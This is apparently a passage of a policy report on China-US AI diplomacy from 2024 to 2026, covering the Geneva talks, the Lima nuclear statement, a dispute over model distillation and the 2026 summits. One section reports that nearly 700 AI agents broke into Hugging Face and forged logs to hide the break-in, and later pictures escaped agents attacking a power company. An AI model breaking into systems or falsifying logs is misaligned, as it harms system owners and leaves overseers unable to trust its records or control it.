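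China answers, correctly, that the attacks were real. In March 2014 attackers with knives killed 31 people at Kunming railway station, and the government blamed separatists from Xinjiang. In a 2019 white paper, the government said it had broken up 1,588 violent and terrorist gangs in Xinjiang since 2014. Chinese officials add that there has been no terrorist attack in the region since the end of 2016 and that the centres taught language, law and job skills. They dismissed the UN office's findings as disinformation.

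This is a good reason to have a counter-terrorism policy, but it does little to justify the method. Leaving home by the back door is not an act of violence, and a decade with few or no attacks does not show that mass detention was necessary. In its own Initiative, China also opposes discrimination by ethnicity and belief in data collection and algorithm design. The Xinjiang platform, as Human Rights Watch describes it, would not meet that standard.

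China has a stronger case when it complains of double standards. At the Security Council in August 2025, according to CGTN (2025), its diplomat Geng Shuang named the East Turkestan Islamic Movement, a Uyghur militant group, among the terrorist organisations active in Afghanistan and South Asia. The UN has had the group on its sanctions list since 2002. The United States removed it from one of its own terrorist lists in 2020, saying there had been no credible evidence for over a decade that the group existed. If the two countries agreed to keep AI away from terrorists, they would disagree about whether the agreement covered this group.

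Western states have no agreed definition of terrorism either. EU members share one, but Britain and the United States each use their own. In July 2025 Britain banned the protest group Palestine Action as a terrorist organisation after activists damaged military aircraft, and police arrested hundreds of people for holding signs in its support. One important difference from Xinjiang is that the group could challenge the ban in an independent court.

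Governments at the UN have been negotiating a comprehensive convention against terrorism for more than twenty years without agreeing on whom it should cover. SCO leaders keep calling for its adoption, although they also have trouble agreeing on this question. The Wire reports that in June 2025 India refused to sign a statement by the SCO's defence ministers because it did not reflect Indian concerns about terrorism. The Tianjin Declaration then condemned particular attacks in India and Pakistan, while the Bishkek text did not name any.

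Testing models avoids most of this dispute, because a tester can check whether a chatbot will explain how to make a nerve agent without deciding whether the person asking is a terrorist. The UN's existing treaties against terrorism avoid it in a similar way, by listing acts such as hijacking an aircraft or bombing a public place. China could narrow its sentence on AI by naming the attacks it wants to prevent, which would leave much less room to treat beards and veils as signs of extremism.

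## The 2024 talks between China and the United States

On 14 May 2024 Chinese and American officials met in Geneva for the first official talks between the two governments on AI. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping had agreed to the talks when they met in Woodside, near San Francisco, in November 2023. China could raise whatever worried it most, because it had no developing countries to win over at the talks and no Western host's draft to answer.

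### Who went to Geneva

The talks lasted seven hours, with roughly nine officials on each side, according to The Japan Times (2024). Tarun Chhabra, who handled technology and national security at the White House, led the American delegation with Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for critical and emerging technology. The Commerce Department, which runs the chip controls, also sent officials. Yang Tao, head of the foreign ministry's department for North American and Oceanian affairs, led the Chinese delegation, which included officials from the ministries of science and industry, the economic planning agency, the internet regulator and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office.

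Geopolitechs inferred from Yang's role that Beijing saw the meeting mainly as a way to manage relations with Washington, as it had seen earlier talks on climate change, and that AI safety came second. If China had wanted to negotiate about weapons, it would more naturally have sent its Department of Arms Control, which represents it on AI almost everywhere else. Neither government listed anyone from its defence ministry.

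Sources disagree about how much technical expertise the delegations had. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) writes that the Americans brought technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks, while the Chinese brought foreign policy experts who wanted export controls lifted. Asia Society says technical expertise was "sorely lacking" and describes the channel as one for generalists. The official accounts name only the leaders, so it is hard to say who is right about the Americans. But Carnegie's description of the Chinese side looks too simple. Four of the six Chinese bodies deal with technology or the economy, and one of them, the internet regulator, was already assessing chatbots before their release.

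### What each side raised

A senior American official said beforehand that the talks would focus on risk and safety, "with an emphasis on advanced systems", according to Radio Free Asia's *US, Chinese officials head to Geneva for AI talks*. The Americans did not expect a deal. They also objected to China's use of AI in civilian life, the armed forces and the security services, which one official said undermined the security of the United States and its allies. American technology controls were "not up for negotiation", the South China Morning Post (2024) reported. Another official told the newspaper that serious talks with China would make the American approach to AI more credible in much of the world.

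The two governments issued separate accounts of the talks. The table compares the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024) with the Chinese foreign ministry's readout, as translated by Geopolitechs.

| Subject | American readout | Chinese readout |
|---|---|---|
| AI risk | Each side's approach to safety and risk management | Each side's view of the risks and its measures against them |
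| What AI should be | "safe, secure, and trustworthy" | "beneficial, safe, and fair" |
| International rules | A "global consensus"; no mention of the UN | A global framework and standards, with the UN in the lead |
| Complaint | Misuse of AI, "including by the PRC" | American "restrictions and pressure" |
| Next step | Keep lines of communication open | Carry out what Biden and Xi had agreed |
| Weapons or terrorists | Nothing | Nothing |

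The White House did not explain what misuse it meant. Geopolitechs guessed that it meant misuse involving surveillance, disinformation and human rights, but the officials' earlier remarks suggest that it also meant military uses. China's complaint was clearly about export controls. CGTN's *China, U.S. hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024), on the Chinese government's English website, words the complaint more harshly, with "repression" where Geopolitechs has "pressure".

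China's readout doesn't fit the critics' view well, because Beijing could choose what to tell the public about the meeting and it chose American restrictions and the UN. The Japan Times reports that both delegations also stressed a wish to prevent disasters such as a computer starting a nuclear war, but this was at least as much an American concern. Twelve days earlier, a State Department official, Paul Dean, had publicly asked China and Russia to promise that only humans would decide to use nuclear weapons, according to The News International's *US urges China, Russia to declare only humans, not AI, control nukes*. Camp and Bachman note that American officials hoped the Geneva talks would soon produce such a promise.

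Each side also doubted that the other would regulate its own companies. Geopolitechs describes several expert discussions that its writer attended in the preceding months. American participants kept asking whether China took catastrophic risks from advanced models seriously. Chinese participants cared more about the limits of export controls, and some thought China was already ahead on regulation because it required safety evaluations and watermarks. They pointed out that the American rules depended on an executive order that might be revoked after the election, as it later was.

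### Why there was no second round

In August 2024 Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, spent two days in Beijing with Wang Yi. They agreed to hold a second round of AI talks "at an appropriate time", according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Wang Yi and U.S. National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan Hold Strategic Communication* (2024). Sullivan discussed AI risk with Xi the next day. The two governments did not set a date for the second round, and in November Donald Trump won the presidential election.

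Asia Society attributes the end of the Geneva talks to staffing. The White House and State Department officials who ran them left with Biden, and no agency with technical knowledge and authority over frontier models had a reason to continue the talks. This explains why the channel ended in January 2025, but not the lack of progress in the previous eight months, when the same officials were still in their jobs.

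The dispute over chips is a likelier reason for that delay. RSIS (2024) warned a week after Geneva that nobody could fully separate AI talks from the rest of the relationship, and cited China's protest about restrictions. China wanted to discuss the controls, but the United States had ruled that out, so Beijing could expect much the same from a second meeting as from the first. The approaching US election probably mattered too, since China had little reason to make concessions to a government that might be gone within months. Both explanations are inferences, because neither government said why it set no date.

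According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the Trump administration was lukewarm about safety talks and dealt with China mostly over chips and computing power. The two governments did not agree to resume the AI dialogue until May 2026.

### The Lima statement

The only agreed result of 2024 came from a meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi in Lima on 16 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific economies and eleven days after the American election. They signed no joint document. Each government described the agreement in its own account of the meeting, and China published two accounts, three and a half hours apart.

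The table compares the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024) with two texts from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024) and *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024). The English versions of all three share the central phrase "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", but the sentences around it differ.

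| Subject | American readout | First Chinese text | Second Chinese text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risks of AI in general | Address them and "improve AI safety" | Left out | Deal with them and "make AI safer" |
| Nuclear weapons | Human control over the decision | Same | Same |
| Other military AI | Develop it in a "prudent and responsible manner" | Left out | Take a "prudent and responsible attitude" |
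| Benefits | "AI for good for all" | Same | "AI for good and for all" |

Some of this language appears to come from China. At the military AI summit in The Hague, China had asked major powers for a "prudent and responsible attitude", and the title of its September 2024 action plan includes "for Good and for All". The nuclear sentence came from the United States, which had made the same promise with Britain and France in 2022 as part of a review of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

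### What the sentence leaves open

The sentence on nuclear weapons covers only the decision to use one. A machine that launched nuclear missiles by itself when its sensors detected an attack would clearly violate it, but far less extreme uses of AI fall outside it.

The Lima statement leaves room for AI in early warning. Suppose software that monitors radar and satellite data warns of missiles landing in fifteen minutes, and a president orders a launch. Because a person made the decision, the launch is consistent with the statement, even if the software had mistaken a space rocket for an attack. The same is true of targeting advice, where a leader with a few minutes to choose might simply approve the first option a program lists. The Seoul summit text, which China had declined to endorse two months earlier, went further because it also covered actions that inform the decision.

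The statement does not cover conventional attacks on nuclear forces, the danger behind China's objection to "absolute military advantage". If the United States used AI to help find China's mobile launchers and then destroyed them with conventional missiles, nobody would have decided to use a nuclear weapon. RSIS cites a January 2024 estimate that China had about 500 warheads and the United States had 3,708.

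The two governments did not define human control either, so one could argue that a leader who authorises an automatic launch in advance, under stated conditions, has made the decision. They also did not provide a way to check compliance.

Chinese experts have since suggested ways to fill some of these gaps. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University considers a total ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic and wants the two countries to agree on red lines and more detailed controls, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, in the newsletter aisafetychina. His colleague Xiao Qian warns that one side could mistake an AI malfunction for a deliberate attack. The two governments have shown less interest in going further, and neither supported the General Assembly's December 2025 resolution on AI in nuclear command.

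### Why China held out

Sullivan had publicly proposed the idea in 2023, calling for "a human in the loop" for the command and use of nuclear weapons, according to Deccan Herald's *US will try to bring China into arms control talks*. He wrote that China agreed after "more than a year of negotiation", but told an interviewer a month later that it had taken "nearly a year", according to PBS's *Fmr. National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on China* (2026). By either account, the negotiation began around the time of Woodside and continued through Geneva and the Seoul summit.

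*China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (Sullivan, 2026) gives the fullest explanation of the delay, citing two reasons that have little to do with AI. Sullivan writes that China habitually distrusts American proposals for reducing risk, and that Russia had opposed similar language in international bodies, so an agreement with Washington would show a gap between Beijing and Moscow. Sullivan was the chief American negotiator and wants credit for a difficult success, but his account fits China's refusal in Seoul.

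Why China then agreed is less clear. In Lima a reporter asked Sullivan whether Beijing had changed its position since Seoul. He replied that he could not speak for its decision-making, according to the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting* (2024). Chinese officials do not appear to have explained the decision either. The Lima wording was narrower than Seoul's, which would have made it easier to accept. China also wanted a calm handover in Washington. Its second account of the meeting lists cooperation "during the transition period of the US government" among the main subjects, and agreeing to a short sentence on nuclear weapons was an easy way to show cooperation.

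### A Chinese preference or an easy agreement

The Americans went to Geneva to discuss advanced AI in general, and the year ended with a sentence about nuclear weapons. That change does not by itself show that China moved the conversation from models to weapons. The first Chinese text from Lima lends the idea a little support, because it kept the nuclear sentence and dropped the one on AI safety. But it also dropped the sentence on other military AI, and the second text restored both missing sentences the same day.

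If the agreement reflects either side's preference for addressing military risk, it is the Biden administration's rather than China's. The administration proposed the nuclear commitment, asked for it in public and spent about a year overcoming Chinese resistance. China would presumably have wanted a military text to include its usual demand about "absolute military advantage", but neither side's account of the AI agreement in Lima contains the phrase.

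A better explanation is that the promise was easy to make. Sullivan said in Lima that he saw no imminent risk of anyone handing nuclear weapons to AI, and that "you need to start somewhere". According to Nover's *China says no to AI-powered nukes*, the United States had already made the promise in 2022 and had dealt with AI and nuclear launch in a memorandum only weeks before the meeting. There is no sign that China planned to automate the decision to launch. So neither military had to give up a system it was known to want, and no company had to do anything.

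An agreement on frontier models would have been much harder to reach. Private companies build them, at least in the United States, which Sullivan gives as one reason AI is harder to negotiate than nuclear arms. Two presidents can promise to keep a decision for themselves, but they could not have promised in Lima that every leading developer would test its models and withhold the dangerous ones. Biden had no law to enforce such a promise, and China would probably have asked for chips in return.

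## The 2026 talks between China and the United States

China and the United States had partly swapped roles by the time they discussed AI again in 2026. In Geneva in 2024, American officials had wanted to discuss advanced models, while Chinese officials complained about chip controls. In 2026, Xi Jinping asked for AI to stay under human control, and Donald Trump dismissed calls to regulate it. The presidents met in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November. The table compares what each side reported about AI after each summit.

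| Summit | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, 14 May | Nothing in the fact sheet | Nothing in the readout; five days later, an agreement to hold talks |
| Washington, 24 September | A dialogue on "risks and benefits" and a channel for incidents | The same dialogue and channel, plus human control and joint prevention of "misuse and abuse" |
| Shenzhen, 19 November | Opposition to global rules, some guardrails, and people involved in military decisions | Attention to security risks, and AI under human control |

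### Beijing in May

AI barely featured in the official results of the first summit. *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, covers Taiwan, trade, the Middle East, Ukraine and the Korean Peninsula, but not AI. The next day Wang Yi answered seven questions about the outcomes without mentioning AI, according to the ministry's transcript, *Briefing by Foreign Minister Wang Yi on China-U.S. Summit and Common Understandings* (2026). The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) lists aircraft, beef and rare earths.

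Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun revealed the agreement to talk on 19 May, in answer to a question at a press briefing. He said that the presidents had discussed AI constructively and that their governments would hold a dialogue on it, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). He wanted the two countries to promote AI's development and improve its governance, but he named no particular danger. Before the summit, analysts thought both leaders feared autonomous weapons, cyberattacks and AI-designed bioweapons, according to The Standard's *China, US should work together to promote AI development, governance*.

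China put more effort into a general formula, a "constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability". Strategic stability is a term from nuclear arms control, but Wang seemed to give it a civilian meaning, explaining it as cooperation, limited competition, manageable differences and peace. Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, compared the two governments' accounts and found "a mutually useful ambiguity", with Washington advertising deals and Beijing promoting a doctrine.

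### What each side wanted to discuss

By July the two governments were planning AI talks for September, the first under Trump, according to Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). The American agenda was fairly specific by the beginning of that month. In the Reuters report *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue*, Chen (2026) cited a person briefed on the plans who said Washington wanted to cooperate on monitoring AI-directed cyberattacks. It had also floated asking American and Chinese laboratories to "police themselves" and share information that could prevent such attacks. Washington also feared a future Chinese model as capable of cyberattacks as Anthropic's Mythos, and it wanted to raise the alleged Chinese copying of American models.

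The first subject had become urgent in July, when nearly 700 AI agents built on OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and forged logs to hide what they had done. No government or terrorist had ordered the attack. Tsinghua University's CISS published a commentary that used the case to argue for more communication between the two countries, and noted that an open-source model from the Chinese developer Z.ai had reportedly helped contain the incident.

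Self-policing is a light form of safety-centred governance. Developers would be expected to monitor their own systems and warn others, but there would be no regulator, risk threshold or penalty. It also depends on trust between the companies, which is very low. An American laboratory that explained how its agents had escaped would be giving technical information to firms that its government accuses of theft.

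Chinese officials repeatedly told their American counterparts that the talks were important, and saw them as a major result for the September summit. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment told Chen that the Chinese side had also expressed concern about whether the United States sufficiently regulated its most advanced models. A blog affiliated with Chinese state media said that any limits on frontier AI should apply equally to both countries' models.

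Chinese experts had raised similar doubts before the Geneva talks. By early September 2026 the American government had still not published the criteria for its voluntary reviews of frontier models. China's security assessments are compulsory, but their results are secret. Each government could therefore fairly say it did not know how well the other checked its own laboratories.

These reported agendas do not fit the critics' account well. The Americans did raise deliberate attacks, but mostly in terms of models' capabilities, and the known Chinese concern was how models are regulated. Neither side is reported to have asked to discuss terrorists.

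Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was to lead the US delegation. China was considering Vice-Premier He Lifeng, who handles economic talks, or Ding Xuexiang, who coordinates technology policy for the Communist Party leadership. No one from the foreign ministry's Department of Arms Control, which usually handles China's AI diplomacy, was named as a possible leader. It was less certain whether either delegation would include people who understood the AI models. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, advised both governments to pair senior officials with technical experts, because they believed mismatched delegations had stalled the Geneva talks.

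### The quarrel over copied models

The copying dispute concerns distillation, in which a developer sends a strong model many questions and trains a cheaper model on the answers. The cheaper model can pick up some of the strong model's abilities without the cost of developing them from scratch.

The United States accused China of copying American AI models in April, shortly before Trump's visit to Beijing, and the Chinese embassy called the charge "baseless", according to The Straits Times' *AI rivalry hangs over Trump-Xi talks* (2026). In June, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused the Chinese company Moonshot AI of distilling Anthropic's Fable model to help create K3. On 8 September, twelve days before Bessent was to meet He Lifeng, three American agencies named six Chinese firms, including Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba. The agencies thought the Chinese government probably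 knew about the copying. China called this "groundless", Lim and Kok report.

In private, Chinese officials seem to have argued differently. At talks in July, they defended distillation as a standard technique, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (2026). That description is fair, since developers everywhere distill their own models, but it does not answer the American complaint, which is about distilling a competitor's model against its terms. One American official told Reuters that Washington saw copying as the main reason the gap had narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one of several factors.

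The dispute put a commercial grievance on the agenda of a safety dialogue, as China had done with chips in 2024. American officials could reply that copying is also a safety matter, because it can spread a model's dangerous abilities to developers who do not share the original's safeguards. Chinese officials could argue just as fairly that a country cut off from chips is less able to test its models. MacCarthy and Schonander wanted to limit the talks to shared technical risks, such as cyberattacks, help with weapons, and unreliable systems. Their proposal excluded export controls, open-source policy and access to American models, which would have removed each side's main complaint from the talks.

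### New York and the incident channel

Bessent and He met at JPMorgan Chase's headquarters in New York on 20 September. Afterwards Bessent told reporters that the AI dialogue now existed and that its next meeting might follow in about two months. He also said the United States had proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security, but did not explain how it would work. Lim and Kok's account relies on Bessent for all of this and quotes no Chinese official on the meeting.

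China confirmed the main points six days later. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) reported that Xi's state visit had produced a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next round in November, and a communication channel for AI-related incidents. The American version, quoted in Yonhap's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), is almost the same, except that it calls the technology "super intelligence", or SI, a name Trump prefers because he thinks "artificial" makes intelligence sound fake. The White House said both leaders had agreed to use the new name, but Xinhua continued to use "AI".

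Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that some people have compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone", but that it was unclear which incidents would justify using it or what the two governments would tell each other. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, also found no definition of an incident in the fact sheet.

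Whether the channel would have been useful in July depends on the definition. Hugging Face is a private company, and the agents that attacked it ran on another American company's models. Under Bessent's test, which is whether there is a threat to national security, Washington could reasonably have treated the break-in as a domestic matter and not told Beijing. But Chinese network operators would have wanted to know that such agents existed, since the next group might have attacked them.

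Suppose the agents had entered the control system of a Chinese power company instead. Chinese officials would see an intrusion from American servers and might suspect the American armed forces. An American official could use the channel to say that the agents had escaped from a company's test and that the company was shutting them down. But the official would first have to learn this from the company, which might have only forged logs to rely on. The Chinese official would then have to believe the explanation, even though a government that had ordered the attack would have a strong reason to give the same one.

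Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University said the channel would need named contacts, a scheme for classifying incidents, and emergency procedures. He thought it could become the first US-China mechanism made for AI crises. One advantage, in his view, was that the two countries would only have to admit that both are vulnerable, without first trusting each other. Manoj Harjani of Singapore's S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies agreed that such a system was readily achievable, but he pointed out that private companies had no part in it, which would be the first problem in the power company example.

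### The Washington summit

Hours before he received Xi on 24 September, Trump wrote online that super intelligence would be a big topic but that he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is". He said that China held the same position and added, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" (the Department of Justice). Xi's public remarks did not support this claim about China. At the White House, Xi said that the two countries had the ability and the responsibility to keep the development of AI "always under human control", according to The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026).

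According to China's readout, quoted in Stan's *‘Always under human control’* (2026), Xi said that the two countries should draw on each other's strengths and "not guard against each other". He proposed that they continue their dialogue and jointly prevent "the misuse and abuse of AI". Xinhua's *Xi says China, U.S. have more reasons to cooperate than compete* (2026) also reports his usual calls for a people-centered approach and AI for good. Unlike China's 2023 Initiative, the sentence on misuse does not mention terrorists or criminals, so it could equally cover a careless company or a hostile government.

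China also published an account of the meeting in which Trump said privately that AI "concerns the future of humanity" and that the two countries should cooperate on it. The White House had not released a readout by the next morning, so for most of a day China's account was the only official record of Trump's views from the meeting. It made him sound far more worried than he did in public. Two days before the summit, he had told the UN General Assembly that the United States would encourage the technology, not rein it in.

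The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) followed late on Friday and, as quoted by Yonhap, described the dialogue as a way "to exchange views". China's account, by contrast, came to describe a firmer commitment. Xi had proposed in the talks that the two countries jointly prevent misuse, and by 26 September Wang Yi was saying that the presidents had agreed to do so, according to PTI's *Xi-Trump summit advances strategic stability in China-US ties* (2026). Unlike an exchange of views, which commits neither government to anything, joint prevention would at least require them to decide what to prevent.

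Military affairs were a small part of the results. Both governments said they would speed up work on military crisis communications, as CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported, but this was separate from the AI channel. Wang said that "fairness" in the new relationship meant neither side should seek "unilateral absolute advantage", according to Xinhua's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026). The phrase comes from China's papers on military AI, where it is about armies. Wang applied it to the relationship as a whole, so it would count against chip controls as well as weapons.

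Kratsios soon wrote that the United States was committed to diplomacy on superintelligence but that talks must not "drift toward global governance", and he rejected any "globalist scheme of control". That position clearly allows a channel between the two governments, but it might rule out common standards for frontier models.

### Shenzhen in November

According to the fact sheet, another exchange was to take place by November. Yonhap took this to mean the presidents' meeting at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. It is unclear whether officials also held a separate round, and neither government appears to have published results from one.

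Trump and Xi still differed in public tone when they met on 19 November. Trump opposed global rules that might control or hold back AI, while Xi asked the two countries to address its security risks and keep it under human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Trump's reason was that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026).

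BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the two countries agreed to set minimum guardrails for AI safety. Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Without details, the term could mean anything from a test that a model must pass to a promise that the two governments will telephone each other.

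Three days earlier, the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including those in foreign data centres where Chinese companies rent computing time. Beijing was unlikely to see this as a gesture of trust, although the United States had also kept its chip policy out of the 2024 talks.

### Bessent's account of a military agreement

The most striking claim about Shenzhen came the day after the meeting, on American television. Bessent told the broadcaster CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed on military AI, and he counted this among the major achievements of the trip. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes him at length. He described the agreement in three ways:

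- people "should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes"
- SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions"
- "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved"

The first version covers every military decision, the second only major actions, and the third only the launch of a major operation. If the third is the real agreement, a general satisfies it by ordering an offensive, even if software then picks every target for a month.

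No one has defined a "major" operation. A single loitering munition attacking a tank is surely not one, so the agreement still doesn't cover the drone with a jammed radio link. An attack by a thousand such drones might count, but a commander could avoid the agreement by sending them in small groups. It is also unclear whether a cyberattack counts as a military operation before it has done any damage. That omission is serious because Washington's original concern was cyberattacks by AI agents.

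"Involved" is weaker than "in control", since a person who watches a screen while a machine selects targets is in some sense involved. The Pentagon's directive already calls for appropriate human judgment without requiring a person to approve each attack, so Bessent's wording would probably change nothing in American practice. China's wording, that relevant weapons must always remain under human control, is stricter than anything Bessent described.

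No written statement released after the talks mentioned the agreement, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (2026). Bessent's words "when it says that both sides agree" seem to refer to a text, but he may have been speaking loosely. A week later, Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reported that neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

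China's reported remarks from Shenzhen neither confirm nor contradict Bessent. Xi's request for human control was about AI in general, and Chinese diplomats have asked for human control of weapons for years, so he could have agreed to Bessent's principle without giving anything up. There is also reason for caution, because in May the White House announced that the presidents had agreed on Iran's nuclear programme and on North Korea, and Chinese statements affirmed neither, as Arms Control Today's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China* (2026) points out. The Chinese press likewise did not affirm the September claim about the name "super intelligence". By contrast, both governments had published the central phrase of the Lima statement on nuclear weapons in the same words, so it is much easier to hold them to that agreement.

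The timing is another reason to doubt how much the agreement meant. As Bessent spoke on 20 November, delegates in Geneva were in the last hours of the Review Conference on autonomous weapons. China and the United States both belong to the convention, but there is no sign that either tried to write its leader's principle into the new mandate.

Whatever its value, this was the only specific promise on military AI to come out of the year's summits, and an American announced it. If the Chinese government had been determined to keep the talks on military risk, it would presumably have publicized the promise too.

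### What the Track II experts proposed

Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai had published more precise ideas in September, shortly before the New York meeting. Both belong to a Track II dialogue, a series of unofficial talks between experts that inform the official ones. Brookings and Tsinghua University have convened it since 2019. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026), also from Reuters, describes three groups of proposals.

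The first concerns nuclear systems. Jiang wanted explicit red lines against letting AI decide by itself to use a nuclear weapon or to attack the other side's nuclear command systems. The Lima statement already covers the decision to use nuclear weapons, but the ban on autonomous attacks against command systems would be new. Neither red line would cover an AI-assisted conventional strike on missile launchers.

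Sisson argued that only people should have the authority to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command, control and communications, or on strategically important infrastructure. She reasoned that an autonomous system may malfunction, exceed its instructions or fall under someone else's control, and that the country under attack may be unable to tell whether the other government ordered the attack. This restriction would reduce the number of such accidents. Jiang also asked for protection of energy, finance and healthcare.

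Jiang's third proposal was a military hotline for AI incidents. He worried that a chain of automatic reactions could escalate before anyone on either side understood how it began. One country's defensive AI might respond to suspicious activity in its networks, and the other country's system might interpret the response as an attack and strike back. With a hotline, one government could tell the other early on that an operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation.

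He also wanted a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two countries could not use the same words to justify different degrees of autonomy. For example, an American officer could read Bessent's word "involved" as approval of a general plan, while a Chinese officer could read it as supervision of each strike, or the reverse. Each could then in good faith accuse the other of a violation.

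These proposals are about war, but the danger in most of them is loss of control, in which a machine does something its operators did not intend. An American and a Chinese scholar made the proposals together, so they do not show that China was steering anyone towards military risk. Neither government has publicly endorsed them.

Both governments also have reasons to avoid firm commitments. The week after the proposals came out, China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, wrote that AI "fundamentally transforms the form of military struggle" and had moved from a supporting to a key role on the battlefield. He cited AI-directed strikes in the American and Israeli war with Iran. In February, Lora Saalman of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute had found signs that both countries were integrating AI more deeply into nuclear and related systems, despite their agreement on who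 decides to launch.

### Why China was the one asking for safeguards

The simplest explanation for China's interest in the talks is that its leaders were alarmed. China's internet regulator had warned of "extreme AI loss of control risks" around the end of August, and a commentary published by Fudan University said both countries had begun to see a need to govern the risks of frontier models. The best evidence is that Chinese officials stressed the talks in preparatory meetings, where there was no public audience to impress. China's networks are as exposed to rogue agents as America's, and Chinese companies had begun to offer products they compared to Mythos.

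Xi asked for little, and alarm about AI does not explain why. His calls for "human control" and for preventing "misuse and abuse" set no test for any developer. The reported American ideas, an alert system and information sharing between laboratories, were more practical, even though they came from a government whose president called the worries of AI executives a "hoax". The proposals suggest a much smaller change in China's position than the two presidents' speeches, which on their own would make China look like the champion of safety-centred governance.

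Diplomatic advantage fills some of that gap. Trump's refusal of global rules let Xi look responsible while conceding almost nothing, and China's quick publication of its readout helped. According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese commentators said Washington had asked for the talks because it feared that China was gaining the upper hand, particularly after 28 countries joined China's AI partnerships in Shanghai. That account flatters Beijing and fits poorly with reports that Chinese officials were themselves eager for the talks.

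A more suspicious reading is that China wants to slow the United States, since limits on frontier models would restrict the country with the best ones most. Earlier in 2026 the US Commerce Department estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading Chinese model, was about eight months behind the frontier, so a pause would give Chinese developers time to catch up. China's questions about how the United States regulates American laboratories would serve that aim.

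There is little evidence for this reading. China is not known to have asked for a pause or a cap on capabilities in any of the 2026 talks, and a limit that applied equally to both countries would stop Chinese companies at the same point as American ones. Lim and Kok note that Beijing also objects to measures that could keep it from catching up. If some in the industry are right that Chinese models may soon lead, a cap would appeal to China even less. The reading still matters because American officials who believe it will treat Chinese requests for safeguards as a trick.

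Genuine concern and the pursuit of advantage together explain most of what China did. A government that was truly worried about AI-driven cyberattacks would want a channel for handling incidents, and one that also wanted credit would talk publicly about human control.

### Whether anyone will follow through

Before the talks began, Samm Sacks of New America, a research group in Washington, expected limited results but thought a channel for sharing observations would be an important start. Earlier crisis lines between the two governments worked poorly. In 1999, after American aircraft accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts. In February 2023, Chinese officials refused American calls about the Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States.

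Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University blames the Chinese system, in which she says nobody wants to talk to the Americans until the top leadership has decided on a response. That can take days, while Jiang's automatic cyber exchange might be over in minutes. A channel could still help if both governments gave junior officers advance permission to share a few facts, such as whether an operation was authorised, but neither has announced such an arrangement.

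The lack of verification is an even bigger gap. The channel relies on each government to report its own failures, including embarrassing ones, and neither can find out what the other has left out. Bessent's military principle would be harder still to check, because a foreign observer who sees a drone strike cannot tell whether a person approved it. The armed forces being checked hold the records that could show this, and they would have to hand them over.

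The wider rivalry may also crowd out the talks, a danger also raised in the commentary from Tsinghua's CISS. In the same interview in which he described the military agreement, Bessent said that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. That position is coherent, but it leaves Chinese officials to wonder whether the alert system is for shared dangers or for monitoring China. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where Reuters expects the unfinished business to be about tariffs.
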